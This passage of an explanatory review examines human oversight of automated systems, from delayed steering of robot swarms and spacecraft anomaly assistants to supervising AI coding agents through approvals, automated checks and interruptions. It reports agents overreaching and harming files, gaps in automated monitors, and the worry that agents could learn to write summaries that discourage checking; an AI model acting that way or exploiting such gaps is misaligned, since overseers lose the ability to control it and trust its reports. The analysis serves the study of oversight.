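It also gives a rough limit on the delay a human operator can tolerate. Suppose an operator sees that a leader is 10 metres from its goal and steers it back at 10 metres per second, slowing in proportion as the gap closes. The eigenvalue becomes 1, so the corrections settle only if the total delay is below 1.57 seconds. Typical human reaction time is 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, according to McCourt (2018). With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and another 1.2 seconds of delay in the video and radio link, the leader would move back and forth in growing swings. An operator who steered half as strongly could tolerate twice the delay, but would take longer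 to bring the leader back.

Someone who already knows what to do can react in half a second. The false push of 12 moves A off the cleared ground in about 1.5 seconds and B in about 2.2. It is hardly realistic to expect an operator to notice the movement, realise that it is an attack and choose a remedy in that time, so the first response has to be automatic. The operator can then decide whether to continue the mission or abandon the attacked vehicle.

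Two operators may make the delay problem worse. If both see the same error and steer the same leader, their corrections add up, and the delay limit in the example falls from 1.57 to 0.79 seconds. Making one operator responsible for each leader avoids this. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) compared pairs of operators who controlled 12 robots each with pairs who shared all 24. Those with 12 each searched somewhat larger areas but found no more victims. A shared queue shortens waits for separate requests, such as those from driverless cars, but steering may work better when one person keeps track of the same machines.

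Operators also need time to coordinate. Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023), in *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*, had 52 people work in pairs to study how different types of communication affected teams that could exchange robots. Goodrich and colleagues simulated operators whose messages to each other took up much of the mission, and compared a hierarchy with a team whose members could all talk to each other. An attacker may also be able to delay the messages between operators.

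### The person in the proofs

These proofs usually represent the person as an input signal. Li and colleagues require the leaders' commands to stay below some maximum strength, but they don't require the commands to be sensible. *Preset-Time and Preset-Accuracy Human-in-the-Loop Cluster Consensus Control for MASs* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the human as one more agent in the network, whose output the machines estimate and follow.

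Suppose there is a mine at 10.7 metres and the operator mistakenly moves the front leader past it to 16 metres. The proof of containment still holds, but B stops on the mine. The proof may also hold if the operator does nothing during an attack because a screen has frozen, since a constant command is a valid signal. "Human in the loop" in the title of such a paper therefore means that the mathematics includes human commands, and is not evidence that a person can detect and correct the machines' mistakes.

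Some models include human limitations. *Stability analysis of human–adaptive controller interactions* (Yücelen, Yıldız and colleagues, 2017) represents the person as a system with a reaction delay and derives a limit for stable control. The model does not cover people who misunderstand what is happening.

Inoue and Gupta (2018), in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, take a more promising approach, in which the controller offers a set of permitted actions and the person chooses any of them. They prove that the system remains stable whatever the choice, as long as the machine and the controller are each stable and the person decides quickly compared with the machine's movements. The convoy could have a similar safeguard. If both leaders drive forward together, a speed limit of 3 metres per second keeps A on the cleared ground whatever speed the operator chooses within it. The limit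 makes human error less dangerous, but it also prevents the operator from going faster when there is a good reason to.

An attacker can also target the operator. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots that people control from a distance, lists attacks that put false content on the operator's display, manipulate delays or induce motion sickness. It recommends that a robot gradually take over when its operator is impaired and give control back afterwards. But an attacker might fake signs of impairment to remove the person from control and then exploit the less capable automation.

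### What experiments with operators have found

Spotting a single missing machine can get harder when a swarm suddenly grows. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. The swarms ranged from 4 to 24 drones, and their size often changed from one clip to the next. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, but with larger changes, accuracy tended to fall after an increase and rise after a decrease.

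By contrast, after a small decrease in swarm size, people often reported a higher workload than when the swarm had been that size from the start, as if some of the earlier strain remained. Larger changes removed this effect. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and using large changes to "shock" operators out of the leftover strain. Using large changes seems risky, at least when adding drones, because large increases also made people less accurate.

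Software could often report a missing drone automatically, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. A hijacked drone may be harder to spot because it stays on the screen and may report that nothing is wrong.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied supervision in military field exercises, the last of which involved more than 100 vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that commanders, like quarterbacks in American football, chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments. They did not drive the vehicles. Their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions (Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*). This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but weaker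 evidence about attacks, because an attacker could wait for the commander to be overloaded, and a few minutes could be enough.

Human intervention can also slow the machines down. In the simulations in *Should we get involved?*, robot teams of every size tested completed requests faster when a human collaborated with them but more slowly when a human intervened. The humans were also simulated, so the result still needs testing with real people.

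In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) tested whether operators could detect hacking by comparing a drone's camera view with its reported position. If the map puts the drone over a car park but the camera shows a river, someone may be spoofing its GPS. The comparison is useful because the attacker may not have altered the camera feed. But if each comparison took 10 seconds, checking 20 drones would take more than three minutes, so software would need to pick out the most suspicious ones.

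Taylor (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, studied how student pilots respond to a similar conflict between sources. The simulator showed false navigation data while the view outside remained correct. Taylor notes that research on spoofing often neglects human factors, although pilots can be deceived too.

Other studies test steering without an attacker. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide simulated robots around hazards that could disable them. Participants could mark areas for the robots to avoid and swipe near trapped robots to free them. In *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, 2026), 17 people steered a swarm with two controllers in three environments. Such experiments can show which controls are fast and easy to use, but not how well operators steer when an attacker is trying to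 deceive them.

None of these experiments had people steer leaders while an attack spread from one follower to another. An experimenter could test this by falsifying one follower's position without warning and recording whether the operator blamed the right machine. In the convoy, the operator would find it difficult to identify the right machine, because A and B end up only 0.7 metres apart, both outside the safe area. An operator who abandoned B would lose a healthy vehicle and leave the attack running.

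## Handling spacecraft faults far from Earth

On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station warned that toxic ammonia might be leaking from the cooling system into the cabin. Software shut off the ventilation, and the crew sheltered in the Russian part of the station. Flight controllers on Earth saw none of the other signs of a leak and traced the alarm to a false reading from a data-handling unit. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and air measurements found no ammonia. Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) use this incident in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* to ask what a crew would do if the same alarm sounded on the way to Mars.

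### How delay moves the work on board

In the ammonia case, software took the step that could not wait, the crew protected themselves, and mission control worked out what was wrong. This division of work depends on quick communication between the crew and mission control. A radio signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon, but between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are.

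| Destination | One-way delay | One question and answer | Three questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 44 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |

Suppose carbon dioxide in the cabin will reach a dangerous level an hour after the first abnormal reading. When Mars is at its farthest, a message to Earth and the reply take 44 minutes to travel, which leaves 16 minutes for the controllers to find the fault and the crew to fix it. If the controllers need to ask even one follow-up question, their advice will come too late. Contact can also fail completely for days or weeks at a time, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

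Mission control can still write procedures, review records and help with faults that develop slowly, but in an emergency the crew has to oversee the spacecraft alone. NASA calls a spacecraft "autonomous" if it can operate without help from Earth, and "automated" if it operates without human control. Making a spacecraft more autonomous in this sense may therefore give its crew more to do.

NASA has tested ways of coping with communication delays in a mock spacecraft on the ground. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes simulated missions with delays of up to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 5 minutes for Mars. Crews and controllers worked once with present-day methods and once with AI-based planning and fault management tools, new displays and new communication rules. The second set-up reduced both groups' workload and made coordination easier. Because it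 changed several things at once, the AI may account for only part of the improvement. The 5-minute delay is also near the short end of the range for Mars.

In a separate seven-month trial on the space station, astronauts used similar software 22 times to manage a water-quality analyser and some of the station's computers. The crew and software succeeded 88% of the time with the analyser, the only one of the two systems for which the researchers knew the right answers.

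### What the crew can override

NASA (2023) sets out "human-rating" requirements for spacecraft that carry people. They give the crew considerable power over the automation, with some exceptions:

- Functions that keep the crew alive must not depend on contact with Earth or on the crew doing anything, because the crew may be absent or incapacitated (NASA's software guidance explains this).
- The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an early return.
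- The crew must be able to override higher-level software, such as an automated abort, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.
- The crew must be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except during the climb through the atmosphere if the forces and heat leave too little margin for manual control to help.

The exceptions are sensible, since a pilot who steered a rocket too sharply in thick air could break it apart. But they mean engineers have to decide in advance when taking over would be more dangerous than leaving the software in charge. The requirements also give the crew causal power without ensuring that they know when to use it.

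Even the meaning of "manual control" can be disputed. NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the company's lunar lander meets the manual control requirement, according to a March 2026 audit by NASA's inspector general (NASA OIG). *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the audit also raised concerns that the uncrewed demonstration flights will not follow the "test like you fly" principle. A test flight that differs more from the real mission can show less about the lander that astronauts will have to control. NASA has since added a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing.

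NASA planned for the astronauts on Artemis II, its crewed flight around the Moon, to steer the Orion capsule by hand near the rocket's spent upper stage and judge how the capsule handled. An exercise like this tests the controls with a prepared pilot, but it can't show how well a crew would take over if the software failed without warning.

### From alarm to repair

Daphne-AT, an assistant developed at Texas A&M University, helps astronauts deal with unexpected readings or events, called *anomalies*, in life-support equipment. If the machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air fails, Daphne-AT and the astronauts divide the work roughly as follows.

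| Step | The crew | Daphne-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that carbon dioxide is rising | Compares live readings with their normal ranges and raises an alert |
| Diagnose | Decide whether the machine, a sensor or something else is at fault | Matches the pattern of readings to known faults and suggests causes |
| Choose a procedure | Decide which repair is right and safe to start | Finds the procedure linked to the suspected fault |
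| Check the result | Confirm that the air is recovering and the sensors are believable | Continues to track the readings |

Daphne-AT gets most of its answers from a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked facts. Selva, Josan and colleagues describe one with several hundred entries and links in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*. It connects pieces of equipment to their known faults, and each fault to a repair procedure. Relying on the graph keeps the assistant from inventing procedures, but limits it to faults that somebody has already described.

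The first version of Daphne-AT also couldn't use what the crew saw. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of readings that could mean either a clogged filter or a broken sensor. An astronaut could find out which by looking at the filter, but couldn't tell Daphne-AT. The team began work on a version that would ask the astronaut to look and then update its diagnosis.

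The team also gave up on letting people question the assistant in ordinary language during one series of tests in a mock spacecraft. Speech recognition worked much worse there than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes, and the crew needed to talk to the assistant hands-free while they held equipment.

### The laboratory study

The first experiment had 12 participants, all graduate students at Texas A&M, with an average age of about 25. Each resolved anomalies in a 3D computer model of a spacecraft habitat, in one session with Daphne-AT and one without. Both sessions had five anomalies. Josan, Dutta and colleagues, in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, reported these averages:

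| Measure | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of 5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| Situation awareness score | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The improvements in performance and workload were statistically significant. The students also took less time with the assistant, and over 70% considered it reliable and trustworthy.

The result for situation awareness was borderline. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution*, the journal paper by Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025), reported no significant change in the total score, although the parts covering understanding and demands on attention improved. The scores came from a questionnaire, so they measure how aware the students felt, and someone who has misunderstood a fault can still feel well informed.

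Each student worked both with and without the assistant, so differences in ability between students can't explain the gains. But Daphne-AT almost always gave the right answer. The study therefore shows that a correct assistant can help beginners, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong answer.

### The tests with experienced crews

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog, or HERA, is a mock spacecraft at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Eight crews of four, including engineers, pilots and other professionals, each lived there for 45 days and tested Daphne-AT while taking part in other studies. In the first mission, each crew member worked alone on six anomalies, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The four then worked together on six harder ones, again using the assistant for half of them.

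After that mission, Daniel Selva, who leads the project, and his colleagues wrote that all their results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. Across the eight crews, however, Daphne-AT had no significant effect on how long people took to resolve anomalies. Selva said in TWiT's *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (2025) that the clear benefits found in the laboratory did not appear in HERA.

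Lower trust probably doesn't explain this. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports an average trust score of 30.7 in the laboratory. For 16 people in four of the HERA missions, the average was 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked in groups. The 4.7-point gap between the laboratory and people working alone in HERA could easily be due to chance, because with so few participants its standard error is about 4 points.

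Selva recalled that a couple of airline pilots, at least one of whom was also mission commander, were more reluctant to use the assistant because they felt responsible and wanted to keep control.

### Why the benefit disappeared

Selva's main suggestion is that the two experiments compared Daphne-AT with different alternatives. Without it, the students had a manual of about 10 pages, while the HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart like those on the space station. The chart lists the signs of each fault next to its cause and the procedure for fixing it. For a simple, familiar fault, reading the chart may be faster than consulting an assistant.

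The HERA crews also had more professional experience, and they had 45 days to learn the equipment and the assistant, compared with about two hours for the students. Because the groups differed in all these ways, the results can't show which difference mattered most. Giving students the emergency chart would be an easy way to test Selva's explanation.

Selva expects such assistants to be most useful for complex or unknown faults. This is plausible for assistants in general, but the one in these experiments relied on a list of known faults, much as the chart does. The team tried to make some scenarios harder by having one failure cause another or by combining several failures. Real emergencies are difficult to reproduce, as Selva acknowledged, and everyone in HERA knew that the air was safe to breathe.

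Tests of an AI assistant should compare it with the best help people would otherwise have. The Austrian Space Forum's *Staying Alive* (2024) describes an experiment in which volunteers on a simulated mission did a task with no support, with an AI chatbot, with human support delayed by 10 minutes, or with both the chatbot and the delayed support. This is closer to the situation of a crew travelling to Mars than comparing the chatbot only with no support, because the crew could still get help from mission control after a delay.

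### Letting the AI investigate but not act

The design proposed by Lopez-Francos and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center would let an AI agent use the crew's observations, which the first version of Daphne-AT could not do. To gather information, the agent can propose questions for the crew or send a robot to inspect something, choosing from a fixed list. The crew must authorise any change to the spacecraft, except for emergency steps approved in advance. When nobody is on board, the system may take only reversible actions that people have already approved.

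In their version of the ammonia alarm, the response would go like this:

1. Software isolates the ventilation, and the crew move to a safe area.
2. The agent asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze or droplets before leaving. Nobody did, which makes a leak less likely but does not rule it out.
3. A flying robot inspects the suspected leak and detects no ammonia. Other data point to a fault in the data-handling unit.
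4. The crew authorise a restart of the unit, and the alarm clears.
5. The crew stay out until a separate measurement shows that the air is safe.

The record separates "measured and found no ammonia" from "no measurement" and "the measurement failed", because a robot that never reached the leak would also have no ammonia to report. The agent can't declare the module safe, even when it is confident that the alarm was false.

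Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype and completed the whole sequence in a demonstration with invented spacecraft data, a wheeled robot and a simulated ammonia reading. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but they have not yet measured whether the prototype helps people make better diagnoses. Automation bias could also make the crew's authority a formality, because a tired crew might approve whatever procedure goes with the agent's leading explanation. A trial should therefore include cases in which that explanation is wrong.

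### What astronauts say and what small tests can show

Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, interviewed 12 engineers, instructors and scientists, and 3 astronauts with about 900 days in space between them. The interviewees wanted an assistant that was reliable, worked without a connection to Earth, adapted to the task, and showed information as well as speaking it. One engineer said that equipment in space has to work "ten times out of ten". Another said that every assistant they had tried had worked very poorly.

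The interviewees saw little reason to ask an AI for help during a spacewalk outside the space station, because the crew can talk to a colleague on the ground whom they know and have trained with. One astronaut warned that waiting for a voice to reply could make a person lose situation awareness. Bensch and colleagues point out that the interviewees' wishes can conflict, since an assistant that responds more flexibly may give more unexpected or wrong answers.

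A survey in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* found a similar preference for human control. None of its 25 respondents, most of whom had been astronauts or taken part in simulated missions, wanted AI to make decisions entirely by itself. But only about a fifth of the target group responded, and a preference for control does not show that people would exercise it well.

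*Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) describes a study in which seven people used a voice assistant called Harmony once before and three times during a two-week simulated Mars mission in the Utah desert. Their questions covered problems including a dislocated shoulder, making pancakes from dried ingredients and a broken water supply. They accepted 71% of its answers at the first attempt, but only two of the seven were satisfied with its first answer about purifying water. Their average confidence in the answers was 66%. They felt less in control of the assistant as the sessions went on, though the questions and working conditions also changed.

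These are users' ratings and don't show whether the answers were right. An untrained person might be satisfied with dangerous advice about a shoulder. Harmony also used an older OpenAI model over the internet, because the team found that it gave faster and more relevant answers than the version they had built to run on board. Relying on the internet makes Harmony a poor test of an assistant for Mars, where a crew could not wait for an answer from Earth.

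Even a test with one astronaut can reveal problems. In July 2025, Jonny Kim commanded four robots in Germany from the space station and could ask questions of a chatbot called NealAI (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ISS robot teaming 'Surface Avatar' test successfully concludes* (2025)). Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues report in *NealAI* that the chatbot named Bert, a small four-legged robot, as the fastest, but later said correctly that it had no information about Bert's speed. It also made up an answer about realigning part of the display. The astronaut rated its knowledge of the mission 3 out of 6.

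In the team's tests on the ground, one of the researchers judged 76% of NealAI's answers to 387 questions correct. When NealAI searched the wrong place for information about the control screen, it answered only 5% of the questions about that screen correctly.

Suppose an assistant has a flaw that one astronaut in five would run into. A test with one astronaut has a 20% chance of revealing it, and a test with seven has a 79% chance. Small tests are therefore good for finding common problems early, but they can easily miss a rare, dangerous one.

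### Checking a rover's drive before it starts

People can override an uncrewed spacecraft's decisions only from Earth. When Mars is at its farthest, a picture of a hazard in a rover's path takes 22 minutes to reach Earth, and the command to stop takes another 22. At its top speed of about 150 metres an hour, NASA's Perseverance rover could cover 110 metres in those 44 minutes. People therefore have to do most of their checking before the rover moves, and rely on its own hazard avoidance during the drive.

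In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory let a generative AI model plan two of Perseverance's drives. The model analyzed images taken from orbit and chose the points the rover should drive through, a job that human planners normally do. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover before sending them to Mars.

This puts the engineers in the loop and gives them plenty of time, because a parked rover can usually wait another day. The virtual copy can reveal commands that the rover can't carry out safely. But it can only test a drive on the terrain people have put into it, so if soft sand is missing from the map, the drive may pass the simulation and the rover may still get stuck.

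## Supervising AI agents at work

A rover can stay parked while engineers check its next drive, but people usually give work to an AI agent because they want it done quickly. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an online shop's login page. Within a few minutes the agent may read dozens of files, search the web, install software, run commands, edit the code and test it.

The developer has much more to check than a radiologist looking at one finding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and everything it produces. The agent generates all this faster than anyone can properly read it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that reading only the finished code isn't enough, because a command can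 delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

Errors also build on each other. If each step is right 99% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, an agent will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that an agent would sometimes make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one, leaving a project whose parts didn't fit together.

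The person using an agent is usually also its overseer. The developer wants the login page to work, and every check delays that. Sterz and colleagues would see this as a threat to the overseer's "fitting intentions", even if the developer is conscientious.

### Five ways to keep a person involved

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Designers can involve the user at five points, and many products combine several.

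| Design | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | The user can stop harm before it happens | The user stops reading the requests |
| Approve only risky actions | The user has fewer requests to read | A dangerous action passes as safe |
| Review the plan | The user makes one decision while thinking about the goal | The agent departs from the plan |
| Interrupt the agent | The agent doesn't have to wait | Nobody is watching at the right moment |
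| Review the finished work | The user sees related changes together | There is too much to read, and some harm is already done |

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long relied mainly on users to approve its actions. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes how the agent can read files freely but must ask before changing anything. Users can stop it at any time or give it standing permission for routine tasks.

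Approval helps only if users can tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, approval requests gave too little information (some involved both). Because the study covered only reports of harm, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

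Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who put much of their effort into preparation. They set limits, agreed plans with the agent and split the work into small tasks that were easier to check. But when they reviewed the result, several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. If the plan was to change the login form and the agent also altered the password database, they could miss the second change.

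They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. One found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A user may therefore be able to stop an agent reliably without being able to redirect it.

Most of the oversight the 17 developers described came after the agent had finished. One developer read every line, while others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Each correction meant more reading, because the agent might have changed something else. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so other developers may have different habits.

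An agent can ask for approval at milestones, which is a compromise between constant requests and a single review at the end. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred this approach. Their preference doesn't show that they would catch more errors with it.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to act but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone can't prove *approval fatigue*, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, although it has led many people to suspect it. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect overseer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

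A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

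This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, though it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison over time is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also benefits commercially if users accept fewer interruptions.

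Experienced users supervise differently. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions and compared users by how many sessions they had completed:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may reflect the change of settings, since a user who approves every action can reject one without interrupting. The reasons for interrupting also provide little evidence about safety. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction,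 and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Someone also has to be present to interrupt an agent, and few people will watch a screen throughout the longest turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many users (64%) often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Careful code review therefore doesn't guarantee that someone is also checking the agent's actions.

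Developers who knew about problems with agents were not more careful when supervising them. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. A survey can't establish the reason for this difference, but the result gives little reason to expect that warning people about incidents will be enough to make them review actions closely.

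Reviewers of finished work also change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed to public projects in 2025. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the reviewers' earliest tenth to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

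Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the study did not measure the code's quality directly. Approval rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the date, which counts somewhat against the idea that the code improved. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well.

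### Letting software approve the routine actions

Anthropic responded to the low catch rate by replacing most requests for approval with an automated check called auto mode. In August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having a similar person also check the commands would have stopped very few more.

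Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project without a check.
2. For most other actions, an AI model makes a quick decision and blocks anything doubtful.
3. The model then reconsiders each blocked action more carefully and may allow it.
4. If the block stands, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to go back to a person.

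The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

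Weaker evidence from ordinary use also favors auto mode over manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison was also with typical users rather than careful ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

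*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested letting users write their own rules for an agent, with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of its actions. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), users' own rules stopped less overreach than either approving each action or automated review, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

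Software that learns rules from past approvals could make this worse. Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed practitioners, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If a tired developer approves ten installations without reading the requests, the software shouldn't learn to allow every installation.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so automated checks will also have to keep improving.

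### Several agents at once

A developer who runs several agents in parallel has to check requests from all of them. Suppose each agent needs approval every 3 minutes and a proper check takes 45 seconds. One agent would take up a quarter of the developer's time. Five would take up 125%, so the developer would have to fall behind or check less carefully, even with no other work to do.

The agents can also interfere with each other. Mitchell and colleagues note that failures can arise when one agent doesn't give another the information it needs. In the online shop, one agent might change the password rules while another builds a sign-up page that follows the old ones. Each change could look correct to someone who reviewed only that change. The talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* warns that keeping track of many agents in the same code could become a problem even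 if none of them is misused or has bad goals.

When a main agent gives a task to a helper agent, the helper receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the helper receives it, while the software can still compare it with what the user said. When the helper returns its results, a second check looks for signs that malicious text in a file or web page has hijacked the helper. If it finds any, it only warns the main agent, which still receives the results.

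### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. In rough outline, they say that an agent produces more than a person can examine and keeps asking for approval, so the person starts to approve quickly. A person who leaves the work to the agent also loses the practice and understanding needed to catch its remaining errors, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation. If the company treats the approvals as signs of success and trains its agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking, which would weaken oversight further.

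The evidence for the parts of this argument differs:

| Claim | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence carried over from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests reduce attention | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests | People pay less attention to repeated security warnings |
| Overseers lose track of the work | Developers describe a superficial grasp of agents' code, and students who used agents understood their code less well | Operators lose situation awareness when automation takes over, in aviation and other fields |
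| Skills fade | 12 of the 21 users in the *Hedwig* survey worried about losing their understanding of their code | Research on automation in industry and aviation, and on other uses of AI |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None | Users prefer chatbots that flatter them |

There is fairly good evidence of approval fatigue, but little evidence that people who oversee agents lose skills permanently. A developer can understand one program less well without becoming a worse programmer. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. A better test would measure how well developers find errors without help, before and after months of using agents, and compare them with developers who kept writing code themselves. Such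 a test is needed soon because Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

The paper's slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", also combines fatigue and skill loss, which need different remedies. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but someone who has lost a skill needs practice.

Supervising agents is hard work for many people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

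### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues want the companies that build agents to design them with the overseer's attention in mind. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking about each one. Software could check whatever doesn't require judgment. Before an important decision, the user could record their own view or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?"

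Organisations that use agents can also help by scheduling breaks, rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. They can choose overseers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the output, and drop targets that reward speed. Organisations can also measure whether people still look for evidence and catch planted errors, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse this monitoring as surveillance.

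Nobody has tested this whole set of proposals on people supervising agents, and some may conflict. Extra questions make people think, but people may click through them too if they appear too often. The testers' catch rate was lower after many requests, so reducing the number of requests is probably a better first step than making each one more demanding. Showing what an action will change may also help. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve several types of sensitive action without close review, though they may just have been more careful people.

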